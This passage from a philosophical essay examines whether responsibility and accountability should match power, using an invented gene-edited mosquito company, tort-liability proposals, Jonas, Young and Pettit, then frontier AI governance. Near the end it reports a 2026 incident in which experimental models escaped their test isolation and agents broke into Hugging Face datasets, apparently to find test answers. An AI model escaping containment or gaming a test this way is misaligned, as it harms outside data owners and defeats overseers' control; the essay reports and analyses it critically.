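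This is an ingenious answer to the problem of having no one left to sue, but the damages needed depend on how often a warning comes before a catastrophe. If only one in ten such systems caused a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit, developers would expect to pay $200 million for imposing $2 billion of expected harm. The damages would have to be ten times as large to close the gap, and a developer might be unable to pay them. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warnings are unlikely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raises another worry, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The suggested remedy is to make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected.

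American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards that are many times the actual harm. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier and with less evidence, since a jury will know how one system failed. He is right about the evidence, but a regulator that estimates the risk correctly can stop the release.

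Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), whom Weil was answering, give liability a smaller role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. According to Weil, they want it mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, worry that strict liability will hinder innovation, and suggest the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model. Weil rejects that model because engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI. A cap on liability would relieve developers of the losses they most need to think about. Weil's argument is stronger if the purpose of liability is to prevent catastrophes and not just to compensate people for smaller accidents.

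Ramakrishnan has since argued that liability is inadequate for advanced AI and in some respects "actively perverse", because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger and releases its system anyway may look worse in court than one that never investigated. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or independent experts to examine systems beforehand. Weil's insurers might do some of this work, if they had access to the systems and could understand what they found.

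Liability also misses some harms altogether. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that Chinese developers learn from. Their progress puts pressure on an American rival, which becomes less cautious and releases a system that hurts people. A court is unlikely to hold the first company liable.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reduce developers' liability, whereas Weil would increase it. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers who chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This could make AI safer if the certifiers demanded more care than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. But certifiers would have difficulty judging how careful developers were, just as the insurer of Shavell's nuclear plant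 could not tell how well the utility trained its operators. Developers would also have a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

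## The principle that responsibility should match power

Insurers and courts can give the mosquito company a financial reason to protect the fish. A director could accept this as a cost of doing business, agree with every factual premise of the argument, and still deny owing the fishermen an explanation. The director would be rejecting only the matching principle, which holds that accountability to others should grow with power over their serious interests.

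### Jonas on distant effects

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had outgrown inherited ethics. Older commandments, such as the one to love one's neighbour, concern people who live at the same time and deal with one another. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a well-considered act. People also thought nature was too vast to damage. In a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, for example, men plough the Earth year after year, yet it remains "unwearied".

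By the 20th century people could damage the whole biosphere and harm people they would never meet. Jonas added that technological changes accumulate, each altering the conditions for the next, so past experience becomes a poor guide. A man who overfishes one summer sees the result and can fish less the next year, but directors who release an edited insect will never meet the people who live with it in a hundred years.

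Jonas concluded that responsibility must extend as far as power does. People therefore have a duty to find out what their actions may do, although their ability to make things usually exceeds their ability to predict the effects. Jonas considered ignorance of those effects a reason for restraint. On this view, the directors cannot defend the release by saying that nobody knows what the larvae will do to the fish. The rule is less helpful when restraint is also dangerous, as it is for the families of Avara.

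Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act only in ways whose effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Immanuel Kant had told people to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow. Jonas replied that someone could will a happy present followed by the end of humanity without contradicting themselves, so a rule against this needs another foundation. He addressed the imperative to governments more than to individuals, whose private choices rarely have such large effects.

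Jonas's imperative protects much less than the matching principle does. Killing the fish in one river does not threaten the permanence of human life, so the company could obey the imperative and still ruin the fishermen. The argument about power relies instead on his broader claim that duty grows with the power to affect others.

Jonas developed that claim in a book published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, explains that the book distinguishes three degrees of power. People gain power over nature, then technology acquires a momentum that its users no longer control, and finally people need the power to limit that momentum. Rosół observes that when enthusiasts and pessimists regard technological progress as inevitable, they leave nobody responsible for it. A director who says that another company would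 have released a similar insect anyway also leaves nobody responsible for the release.

The model for this kind of duty is the care owed to a newborn. *Responsibility* (Chernilo, 2017) explains that Jonas thought a baby's mere breathing places a duty of care on the people around it. The parents need not have promised anything, and the baby gives nothing in return. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas paired the parent with the statesman, who is also responsible for people in his power.

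Jonas believed the newborn showed that a duty can follow directly from a fact. Chernilo finds this appeal to nature rather naive, and a critic could say the example works only because everyone already thinks babies matter. But hardly anyone doubts the duty itself. It is a clear case of a duty that comes from one party's power and another's helplessness, without any agreement between them.

### A duty of care without accountability

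Parents have duties to a newborn but are not accountable to it, because a baby cannot ask questions, judge the replies or impose a sanction. If this model case of Jonas's is a good guide, greater power may bring greater duties without more accountability to the people under that power.

Jonas noticed that elected governments answer to people who are alive now, and that future people will be able to complain only when the culprits are gone. That could be a reason to appoint someone to demand answers on their behalf, but Jonas considered giving power to people who would act well without having to answer to anyone. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith, 2013) describes the advantages he saw in autocracy, the main one being that a ruler could impose unpopular limits on consumption without first persuading a majority. Jonas thought that only an elite could take on this responsibility for the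 future, and he considered whether its members might have to deceive the public, as the rulers do in Plato's "noble lie".

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, denies that Jonas was recommending tyranny. On this reading, Jonas described a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" to warn people what an ecological crisis might force on them if they did not restrain themselves in time. He wanted change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and hoped the grim truth might inspire people without any lie. Dinneen may well be right about what Jonas intended, but a tyrant who cared for future generations as a good parent cares for children could still fulfil a duty of care without having to answer to anyone.

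Tiarsmith's objections to autocracy are mostly practical. An autocrat belongs to the present generation and is just as tempted to favour it. If the autocrat does not care about the future, nobody can vote them out. Limits on how millions of people use technology also work only if most of them cooperate. People do not need to understand the science to accept the duty, since they floss on expert advice without knowing why it works.

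These are good reasons to think accountable rulers would do their duty more reliably. But the matching principle also applies to a company that takes perfect care of the fish. To get from a duty of care to a duty to answer, the argument also needs the premise that people who control something others own or depend on owe them an account of how they use that control. If those others cannot judge for themselves, someone independent should receive the account for them.

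Suppose a man takes his neighbour's savings without asking, invests them and returns them with a profit. The neighbour can still demand to know what he did and why. A hired adviser would have to show the accounts, and it would be strange if the man owed less of an explanation because nobody had hired him. The mosquito company is in the man's position, since its directors risked the fishermen's livelihoods without permission.

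The same premise explains why parents seem to be an exception. Doctors, relatives and courts can question them on a baby's behalf, and as the child grows, the parents owe more of the explanation to the child. Parents who move abroad need not justify the move to a baby, but they owe a sixteen-year-old their reasons. The fishermen of Corland are adults who can judge what happens to their river, so if the company looks after them well but refuses to explain its decisions, it treats them like infants.

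However, not every kind of power creates this obligation. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street without owing an explanation, because the older shop had no claim to be chosen, like the suitors in Nozick's example. The premise therefore depends on a view about which interests people must respect, and those who disagree about property or competition will also disagree about who has to answer to whom.

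### Vulnerability, connection and fairness

Robert Goodin justified the duty without relying on Jonas's view of nature. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that duties to children, patients and clients arise because their interests are vulnerable to another person's choices, and that greater vulnerability makes the duty stronger. He rejected the common explanation that these duties come from promises or agreements. If a fisherman gets nine-tenths of his income from the river and a net-maker gets a tenth of hers from selling to him, the company owes more to the fisherman.

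This account explains the proportion between power and duty better than Jonas's does. Vulnerability also provides a reason to connect the duty to protect people with the separate duty to answer to them. People who depend on a company's goodwill are more vulnerable if they cannot question the company, so making it answer to them is one way of protecting them.

Goodin's view is also awkward for critics of the release. The families of Avara are vulnerable to the company too, because only the company has the insect. On his view, the company would owe them a strong duty even though it did not cause their malaria, and it would have to answer to them for any delay. Those who see an important moral difference between imposing a risk and withholding a benefit will want to limit Goodin's principle here.

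The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that no single powerful party causes. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing made in sweatshops, where workers, often girls of 13 or 14, might work up to 16 hours a day. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which ordered them from an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among many factories, and some of it went to people sewing at home. Factory owners who broke labour laws were to blame, but many were close to bankruptcy and said they could not afford to treat workers better.

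Under Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns what people should do next and does not imply guilt. Young meant it to supplement blame and liability, which she thought left out too many of the people involved. She drew on Onora O'Neill's argument that people whose plans rely on the work of others have obligations to those others, wherever they live.

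In the longer version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young proposed that responsibility for an injustice varies with power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Privilege here means benefiting from the injustice, interest means having a stake in ending it, and collective ability means being able to act through an existing group.

| | Power over conditions | Benefit from low wages | Interest in change | Ability to act together |
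|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | Great | Great | Small | Great |
| Small factory owner | Small | Small | Mixed | Small |
| University that buys shirts in bulk | Some | Small | Small | Great, through students and other universities |
| Single shopper | Almost none | Small | Small | Small, unless shoppers organise |
| Garment worker | Small | None | Great | Great where unions can operate |

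Young's view differs most from the matching principle in how it treats sweatshop workers. They have little power, but Young thought they shared the responsibility because they had the strongest interest in change and useful knowledge of the factories. Employers' own inspection schemes often failed when they left workers out. Young's view sensibly explains who should help to organise reform, but not who should have to answer for sweatshops. It would be absurd for an inquiry to demand that a garment worker justify them. Of Young's four factors, power best explains a duty to answer.

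*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) tries to clarify what "connection" means, which Young had left undefined. The political theorist Mara Marin agrees that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but objects to explaining the difference by the benefits they receive or their unequal power over outcomes. Marin thinks the responsibility comes from the positions, because these give people the power to change unjust structures. The mosquito company's directors would be responsible whether the explanation is power or position, since they have power over the river only because of the positions they hold.

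A simpler ground is fairness, the idea that whoever gains from an activity should bear its costs. This is a strong argument for making the company pay for the fish, but a weak one for accountability, where power is a better guide than gain. Suppose a charity had released the same insect for no fee. It would owe nothing under this rule because it gained nothing, yet it would have had just as much power over the river. A child in Avara who escapes malaria gains more than any director but had no part in the decision.

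### Four hard cases

If more power always meant being easier to punish, the matching principle would condemn some arrangements that most people value.

A surgeon has great power over an unconscious patient, who cannot question anything during the operation. The patient's consent permits the surgeon to cut, but the surgeon is still accountable. The patient can ask for explanations before and after, complain or sue, and other surgeons can judge the technique. The surgeon is accountable for the care taken, though not for every death. Suppose one surgeon operates on 100 patients and lowers their risk of dying from 50% to 10%, while another operates on 100 patients and lowers their risk from 3% to 1%. The first can expect ten deaths and the second only one, but the first saves about forty lives and the second about two, so a hospital that punished surgeons for deaths alone would punish the one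 who saved more people.

A central banker can put people out of work by raising interest rates, and many governments prevent voters from dismissing the banker for it. This makes a promise of low inflation easier to keep, so voters may benefit from being unable to punish each unpopular decision. A legislature can still set the bank's goal, question its governor in public and change the law that makes it independent. The banker has to explain the decisions and show that they were honest attempts to meet the goal. People abroad have a stronger complaint, because when the American central bank raises rates, foreign companies with debts in dollars may have to pay more, but their parliaments cannot summon its chair or change its goal. American voters may have good reasons to accept the bank's independence, but they cannot consent to it for people in other countries.

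A judge needs still more protection from the people whom a decision affects, because a defendant who could cut the judge's salary could use that threat to avoid prison. The judge normally has to hear both sides, give reasons and let a higher court review the ruling, and can lose office for taking bribes. These rules give the losing party an answer but no control over the judge. Supreme courts are harder to fit into the principle, since they have the most power and, because appeals have to end somewhere, no court above them. If accountability consisted only of the threat of reversal or dismissal, it would be weakest where judicial power is greatest. But the duty to explain can still grow with power, so a supreme court may owe the public much fuller reasons than a traffic court does.

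It is less clear how much power a scientist has. Suppose a biologist publishes a method for spreading an edited gene through wild insects, and years later a stranger uses it to destroy a country's bees. The biologist was one cause of the loss but had no control over the method once it was public. The biologist did control the decision to publish, and should be able to say what misuse a careful expert would have foreseen and whether a less detailed paper would have been as useful to science. Publishing instructions for making a virus more contagious requires much more explanation than describing how an enzyme works. A full public explanation might teach people how to cause harm, so an independent committee may have to hear it in private. The committee should hear it before publication, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have copied.

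### Allowing for deliberate insulation

The surgeon, the banker, the judge and the scientist are all still accountable in some way. Protecting them from one sanction, such as dismissal for an unpopular decision, can still leave them required to explain their decisions, subject to outside review, and open to penalties for dishonesty or neglect. The matching principle can allow for this if it is stated as follows, where a legitimate interest is one that others have a duty to respect.

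People who have power over others' serious and legitimate interests owe them an account of how they use that power. The account should be more thorough when the possible effects are more serious and lasting. A society may shield some decisions from the people they affect if this serves those people, and if they, or someone independent acting for them, can examine and change the arrangement.

The mosquito company's secrecy about its test results fails this test. The company chose secrecy to protect its income, and the fishermen cannot change that. If Avara's parliament had passed a law to protect commercial secrets, Avara's citizens could at least elect a parliament that would repeal it, but the people of Corland could not. Jonas's well-meaning elite would also fail if it ruled by a noble lie, because such a lie stops working once people can examine it. Future people cannot yet consent or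 examine anything, so someone independent has to question decision-makers for them.

Accountability can only be roughly proportional to power. No one can show that a company with power over three rivers owes exactly three times as much explanation as one with power over a single river. People can still make useful comparisons, for example that an irreversible release calls for a more thorough review than a trial in a sealed laboratory.

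The exception for insulation is also open to abuse, since almost any powerful organisation can claim that its independence serves the public. The decision-maker should therefore have to prove that claim to someone else. Supporters of the all-affected principle may still want more than an account of the decision, and think the people affected should have a share in making it. The restated principle allows this, but it requires at least an account, even when insulation is justified.

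### People with little power

The technician who opened the cages has little to answer for under this principle, but even a little power carries some responsibility. A junior engineer who tests the larvae and finds dead fish in the tank may be the only person who knows for a few days. The engineer can warn the company or hide the result, and should have to answer for that choice. Reporting the result to a manager usually carries little risk. Going to a newspaper may end the engineer's career, so the duty to do so is much weaker unless the danger is grave. If the directors hear the warning and go ahead, they have to answer for the release.

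Single users have even less influence. Young reports that garment workers' wages were often under 6% of the retail price, so a shopper who refuses a $50 shirt withholds less than $3 in wages and shortens nobody's working day. Campaigners rarely asked for factories to close, because others would probably open elsewhere. Shoppers can achieve more together, for instance by persuading a university or a city to buy only from suppliers that meet certain standards. McKeown similarly argues in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that individuals should take part in global civil society, and in *With Power Comes Responsibility* considers how people with very little power can press powerful agents who are morally responsible. Young conceded that nobody can work against every injustice they contribute to.

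Young thought that blame often makes people defensive and that appeals to shared responsibility do more to get them to act. This may be true of shoppers and small factory owners, who had few choices. It is less convincing for the mosquito company's directors, who could have stopped the release.

Directors also have power over their employees. If they dismiss the junior engineer for reporting the dead fish, they owe the engineer an explanation too, and someone other than the directors should judge whether it is good enough.

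## Unchecked power as a wrong without harm

Suppose the mosquito company's directors like the junior engineer and would never dismiss anyone for bringing bad news. If they could still change their minds, and nobody could overrule them, the engineer speaks freely only because they allow it. Some philosophers think this gives the engineer a complaint even if the directors are always kind. If so, the people of Corland may have a complaint against the company even if its insect benefits everyone.

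### The kindly master

This view comes from the political thought of the Roman republic, and Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive it. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* notes that this seems odd, since the slave is better off but still has a master. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

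Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds that the choice is free only if no doorkeeper could shut them. Even if a doorkeeper lets everyone through, the doorkeeper still decides where each person can go.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as the power to interfere with another person's choices at will, or more or less at will. Interfering with a choice means removing one of the person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The people subject to this power need not know about it, but those who hold it must know that they have it.

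On this definition, imposing a risk can count as interference, because making a bad consequence of an option more likely is one way to replace that option. A fisherman who could once have spent his savings on a boat for a healthy river can now only buy one for a river that may die. The directors do not want to hurt him, but they have knowingly changed his options.

Pettit objects to such power most when it reaches the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to live well in their society and can all exercise at the same time, such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs. By his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection need not be complete, and the prospect of public disgrace is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful.

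Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that the more basic complaint is about being someone's inferior. As Pettit explains, Kolodny thinks this happens only between individuals who deal with one another, and only if it shows in how they act or feel. The engineer could be the directors' inferior in this sense, but a fisherman who has never heard of the company could not. Pettit's account covers the fisherman, which is an advantage for anyone who objects to the power of distant companies. A critic could equally take Kolodny's account as a reason to think that such power is not much like slavery.

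### When power counts as controlled

Power over other people is not domination if they control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her choices, but on terms she set.

Republican writers disagree about what control requires. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the procedural account, power is controlled if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably limit how the power-holder acts. On the democratic account, which Pettit favours, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. If Avara passed and enforced a strict public law on edited insects, the company's power over Corland might count as controlled on the procedural account. It would still be uncontrolled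 on the democratic account, because nobody in Corland can change Avara's law.

Citizens control a government, according to Pettit, if they share equally in three kinds of control.

- Discipline limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, separate branches of government, entrenched rights and a requirement to justify decisions by reasons that all sides consider relevant.
- Contestation lets people challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, with reliable information about what the government has done.
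- Selection means electing legislators, and appointing judges and other specialised officials under transparent rules.

Every law will displease someone, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". Those who lose should have reason to think they were just unlucky, and not that someone hostile or indifferent to them made the decision. The fishermen of Corland have no reason to think they were just unlucky, because nobody who took part in the decision had to consider them.

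Control also requires more than an explanation. If the company published its reasons for every release, but nobody outside it could stop or punish the directors, the fishermen would understand their situation better without gaining any power over it.

### Technologies that people cannot avoid

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were throwing rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that "they didn't ask us". Maheshwari and Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that the testers wronged this family although the boy was unhurt. Like Pettit's doorkeeper, the testers could decide how safe the street would be, and the family could do little to avoid or contest the decision. The family's complaint would seem weaker if the residents had controlled the tests. The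 rival view that risks are wrong because they leave people with fewer safe options doesn't explain this difference, since it would make the complaint equally strong in both cases.

In South Africa, millions of poor people could not avoid Cash Paymaster Services, a company that distributed welfare payments for the government. *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) describes how the company used the data it collected to help its sister companies sell things to welfare recipients, taking the money directly from their welfare accounts. The government kept the company on even after a court ruled against it, because the payments would otherwise have stopped.

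Taylor argues that companies should meet the standards of public bodies if they act on whole populations and people can no longer avoid them. At present they often do not. For example, when Britain's health department gave Amazon free use of material from the National Health Service, it withheld parts of the contract to protect Amazon's commercial interests. Taylor adapts five questions that the politician Tony Benn used to ask of powerful people, ending with "how can we get rid of you?" In Taylor's version, a company should have to say how its technology affects people at scale, whether a stated purpose limits what it does, whether it is accountable for its effects, whether the public can see and contest its contracts, and whether its role will end. Taylor considers accountability the most important, because without it the company can answer the other questions however it likes.

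This proposal depends on what a company does rather than who owns it, so it would not affect most businesses. It is harder to apply when a company becomes unavoidable gradually. By the time the government has good reason to treat the company as a public body, getting rid of it may already be too difficult, as it was in South Africa.

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) finds the same problem in the AI systems that hospitals, courts and government offices use. People can give up Facebook with some difficulty, but they can hardly live without health care or public administration. Maas calls those who develop and deploy the systems "shapers" and everyone else "the affected", and argues that the shapers dominate the affected for three reasons: the shapers make the decisions, the systems are so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone to account for them, and wider social and economic arrangements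 make the decisions hard to challenge.

Many critics of technology companies say that unchecked power leads to a loss of freedom, for instance when a company uses people's data to steer their behaviour. Maas thinks the unchecked power is itself the loss of freedom. If Maas is right, making a benefits system perfectly fair, or explaining every decision it makes, would not be enough to free claimants who had no way to contest the system. But an elected government usually chose the system, and claimants can vote against that government. Whether they are dominated therefore depends on whether voting, complaining or suing can change the system.

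### Purpose, method and authority

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains why it is worth asking who runs a powerful system even if the system does good. The title refers to automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know and have and what their options will be. Examples include search engines, systems that recommend social media posts, and programs that help judges decide on bail.

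Lazar measures such power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of the person's life it covers and how many people it reaches. Weak influence over many people can add up. Suppose ten million voters are evenly divided between two candidates. A company that makes each voter half a percentage point more likely to support one of them has hardly any power over a single voter, but it can expect to give that candidate a lead of about 100,000 votes.

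According to Lazar, power over others is open to objection on grounds of freedom, equality and collective self-government, whatever its purpose. Good results may outweigh this objection, but only power that meets three standards fully answers it. The power must serve a justified purpose. Those who hold it must use it in the right way, which usually means treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and allowing people to contest decisions and remove officials who misbehave. They must also have the authority to hold it, which should come from the people they govern, especially when the institution plays a large part in those people's lives.

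The third standard is the most demanding for private companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps to trace an infected person's contacts. These apps would probably have worked best alongside human contact tracers, but that could have created a central record of whom everyone had met. Google and Apple controlled the software the apps needed, and they chose a design that protected privacy but could not assist the human tracers. Lazar thinks democratic health authorities should have made this choice, even if the companies struck the right balance. Even if a government with a list of everybody's contacts would be more frightening than Google and Apple, that is a good reason to limit what governments may do with the list, and it does not give two companies the authority to decide for everyone.

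### Orders and customers

Interference does not require an order. A master who quietly locks the gate at night removes an option from his slaves without commanding them to do anything. This answers an objection that a director of the mosquito company could raise, that private companies, unlike governments, do not order anyone about. Taylor agrees that technology companies don't conscript people or go to war, and that theories about state coercion therefore fit them poorly.

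Dissatisfied customers can often go elsewhere, as the director could point out, and well-run markets can reduce domination. A baker with ten competitors nearby has very little power over anyone who wants bread. But the option to leave protects only customers, and Taylor points out that a company may act on people simply as members of society, as the mosquito company does with the fishermen.

Even customers who stay may not approve. Taylor cites US research by Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who found that people thought nothing they did about corporate power would make a difference. Such people keep using a service because they see no reasonable alternative, much like Hume's passenger on the ship.

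### Whether domination is everywhere

If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, everyone may seem to dominate everyone else. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who, as a hobby, secretly kept some nuclear missiles in working order during the 1990s. He had no wish to fire them. Gaus thought it absurd to say that people everywhere became freer when the general gave up the missiles. Paul Sagar made a similar point about OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which could raise prices sharply at any time.

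Some republicans reply that domination exists only within a social relationship, so the general dominates nobody. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply because people can be at someone's mercy without knowing it. It accepts that the general dominates people and treats his missiles as a sign that safeguards such as weapons inspections and enforceable international law are missing. This is convincing about the missiles, since hardly anyone would let a private citizen keep them just because he seemed harmless.

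The claim that OPEC dominates everyone who buys petrol is less convincing. If so many parties dominate so many people, calling something domination does not show that it is urgent. Republicans therefore need to limit what counts as domination and distinguish degrees of it. Accidents and natural disasters do not count. Pettit also separates power that someone already has from power that someone might acquire, so the chance that strangers will form a gang matters only as far as it is likely. Existing powers differ in how easy they are to use, how much damage they do and how long they last. By these measures, the power to irreversibly release an insect into three countries is far more serious than the power to raise the price of bread.

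Other critics think only the likelihood of interference matters. Suppose two companies each have a 1% chance per year of releasing a strain that would harm Corland. One could do so whenever it liked, but its directors are kind. The other needs the approval of Corland's parliament, which makes a bad mistake about once a century. For these critics, the two companies are equally threatening. Republicans think the second arrangement is better, because the people of Corland can remove the politicians who made the mistake and change the rules, whereas they can only hope that the first company's directors stay kind. The critics can answer that this control matters only because it makes later mistakes less likely, but many people would also value the control itself.

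### Majorities that dominate

Public control can give a majority unchecked power over a minority. Suppose fishermen are 1% of Corland's voters and the other 99% vote to dam the river for cheap electricity. Each fisherman has an equal vote, but together they have no chance of winning.

Pettit's conditions partly address this. Entrenched rights would prevent the majority from making some decisions, and changing those rights might require more than a simple majority in a referendum. The fishermen could also challenge the dam in court, and the government would need a justification that treated their interests as equal to everyone else's. If they still lost, they might have reason to think it was tough luck, though that would be much harder to believe if they had lost on every issue for thirty years.

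Protecting minorities also has drawbacks. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* acknowledges that the more safeguards a constitution fixes in advance, the fewer decisions citizens can make for themselves. Judges who enforce the safeguards also hold power. These problems are reasons to limit majorities and judges, but not to leave the river to a company that the fishermen can neither vote out nor take to court.

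### Caring only about results

Someone who cares only about results can explain the example of the kindly master differently. Real masters were often cruel, and a kind one could die and leave his slaves to a cruel heir. People therefore have good reason to distrust all masters, and this distrust may persist even when they imagine one who will never do any harm. Power without accountability would then be bad only because it tends to cause harm.

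This explanation is hard to refute, because no real master is certain to stay kind. But it implies that someone who cares only about results must have no preference between a dictator and a democracy that would produce exactly the same results forever. Most people would prefer the democracy, though it isn't contradictory to have no preference.

Republicans need not claim that freedom from domination outweighs everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one good among several, using parents as an example. Laws that protect children have usefully reduced parents' power over them, but removing all that power might destroy family life. Similarly, saving thousands of children from malaria may matter more than whether the fishermen had control over the company.

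### A safe release and a fair vote

Two invented cases separate harm from domination. In one, the company releases an improved mosquito without asking anyone, including Avara's ministry. Malaria disappears from Avara and Bessin, and in Corland the fish thrive on the edited larvae, so catches rise. In the other, Corland's own government proposes an insect that will kill a crop pest and cannot survive abroad. It publishes its tests, hears the fishermen's objections and lets a court review the plan. The release wins a fair referendum with 60% of the vote, and the insect then kills the fish.

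| | The company's mosquito | The government's insect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the fishermen | Larger catches | No fish |
| Who outside the decision-maker could have stopped it? | Nobody | Voters and the court |
| If only harm wrongs people | The company wronged nobody | The government wronged the fishermen |
| If domination wrongs people | The company wronged people in all three countries | The government did not dominate the fishermen |

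Some people who object only to harm judge a decision by what its makers could have foreseen. They would excuse the government if no reasonable test could have revealed the danger, and condemn the company if it had taken a reckless risk. But they would find no fault with a company that had tested its mosquito carefully.

The company's mosquito turned out well, so anyone who accepts the argument about power has to believe that people can be wronged without being harmed. Those who object only to harm can argue only that a lack of accountability makes harmful decisions more likely.

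Someone can object to domination without approving of everything voters decide. The government may have been careless, and even if it wasn't, it may owe the fishermen compensation. Objecting to domination also doesn't commit anyone to thinking the company should have kept its mosquito in the laboratory while children in Avara died of malaria.

The company should no longer be free to do the same again. Its success with one insect gives the people of Corland no control over the next. If the company had destroyed its stocks and closed down after the release, there would be little left to change, and the fishermen could ask only for an explanation. A mother in Avara whose child is alive because of the mosquito may not care whether anyone asked her. She can give up her own complaint, but she can't give up the fishermen's complaint for them.

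## Advanced AI as a test of the argument

The mosquito company fits the four premises neatly because it is imaginary. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are a harder test because their products already help many of the people they may endanger, some of their leaders say they have too much power, and their defenders have serious replies to the argument.

### A few people at a few companies

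In November 2025 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Altman runs OpenAI, the rival company that makes ChatGPT. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies were making decisions about AI. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

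The directors of a parcel company are unelected too, so the premise about control also requires that the decision expose many other people to serious effects. An incident in July 2026 gave a small example. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could break into computer systems, and the models got out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

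The damage was slight, but the owners of those datasets had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test. The damage also happened without OpenAI releasing the models, as if the mosquitoes had escaped from the laboratory before the directors voted. With AI, decisions about training and testing can expose outsiders to harm, just as decisions about release can.

The much larger effects are still predictions. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers at the launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others. Signers later numbered 1,171, including Amodei and OpenAI's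 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These people know more than almost anyone about what their employers are building. They may overrate the importance of their own work, but a company that dismissed the danger would have to explain why its senior scientists signed.

### Approval before building

Most debate about controlling AI concerns how companies should build it. In *AGI and Democracy* (the cover is dated March 2023, but the text is from 2024), Lazar and Pascal also ask whether companies should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human.

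Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI would change nearly everyone's life, and that in a democracy the people are supposed to govern together as equals. Societies have slowed or stopped work on other technologies, such as human cloning, so building AGI is a choice rather than inevitable, and a few people at a few companies are making it. Lazar and Pascal call this "self-evidently undemocratic". They want the public to decide beforehand whether to build AGI, as well as to set rules for how.

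Lazar and Pascal would not be satisfied with public consultation. They think some AI companies have brought about improvements by inviting ordinary people to contribute to decisions about their systems. But a company that accepts "inputs" still controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. The mosquito company could let the fishermen of Corland choose the month of the release without asking them whether to release anything. Lazar and Pascal also doubt that an unusual corporate structure can make a board represent the public, because investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will end up setting its agenda.

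They would also object even to an AGI that did exactly what people asked. If it governed better than people do, societies would be tempted to let it make more and more decisions, including which goals to pursue. People could in principle take the power back, but experience with automation suggests that people who supervise a capable machine often fail to use their controls.

The case for approval in advance is strong because a forum that judges afterwards may be unable to undo the effects, but it is less clear what the public would vote on. The mosquito company's directors voted once, on one release, whereas AI companies have moved towards general abilities through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, so no single model was the obvious one to hold a referendum on. Lazar and Pascal wrote that existing systems were "undoubtedly far from AGI". Two years later, with no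 public vote in between, more than a thousand of the industry's employees thought AI might soon automate AI research.

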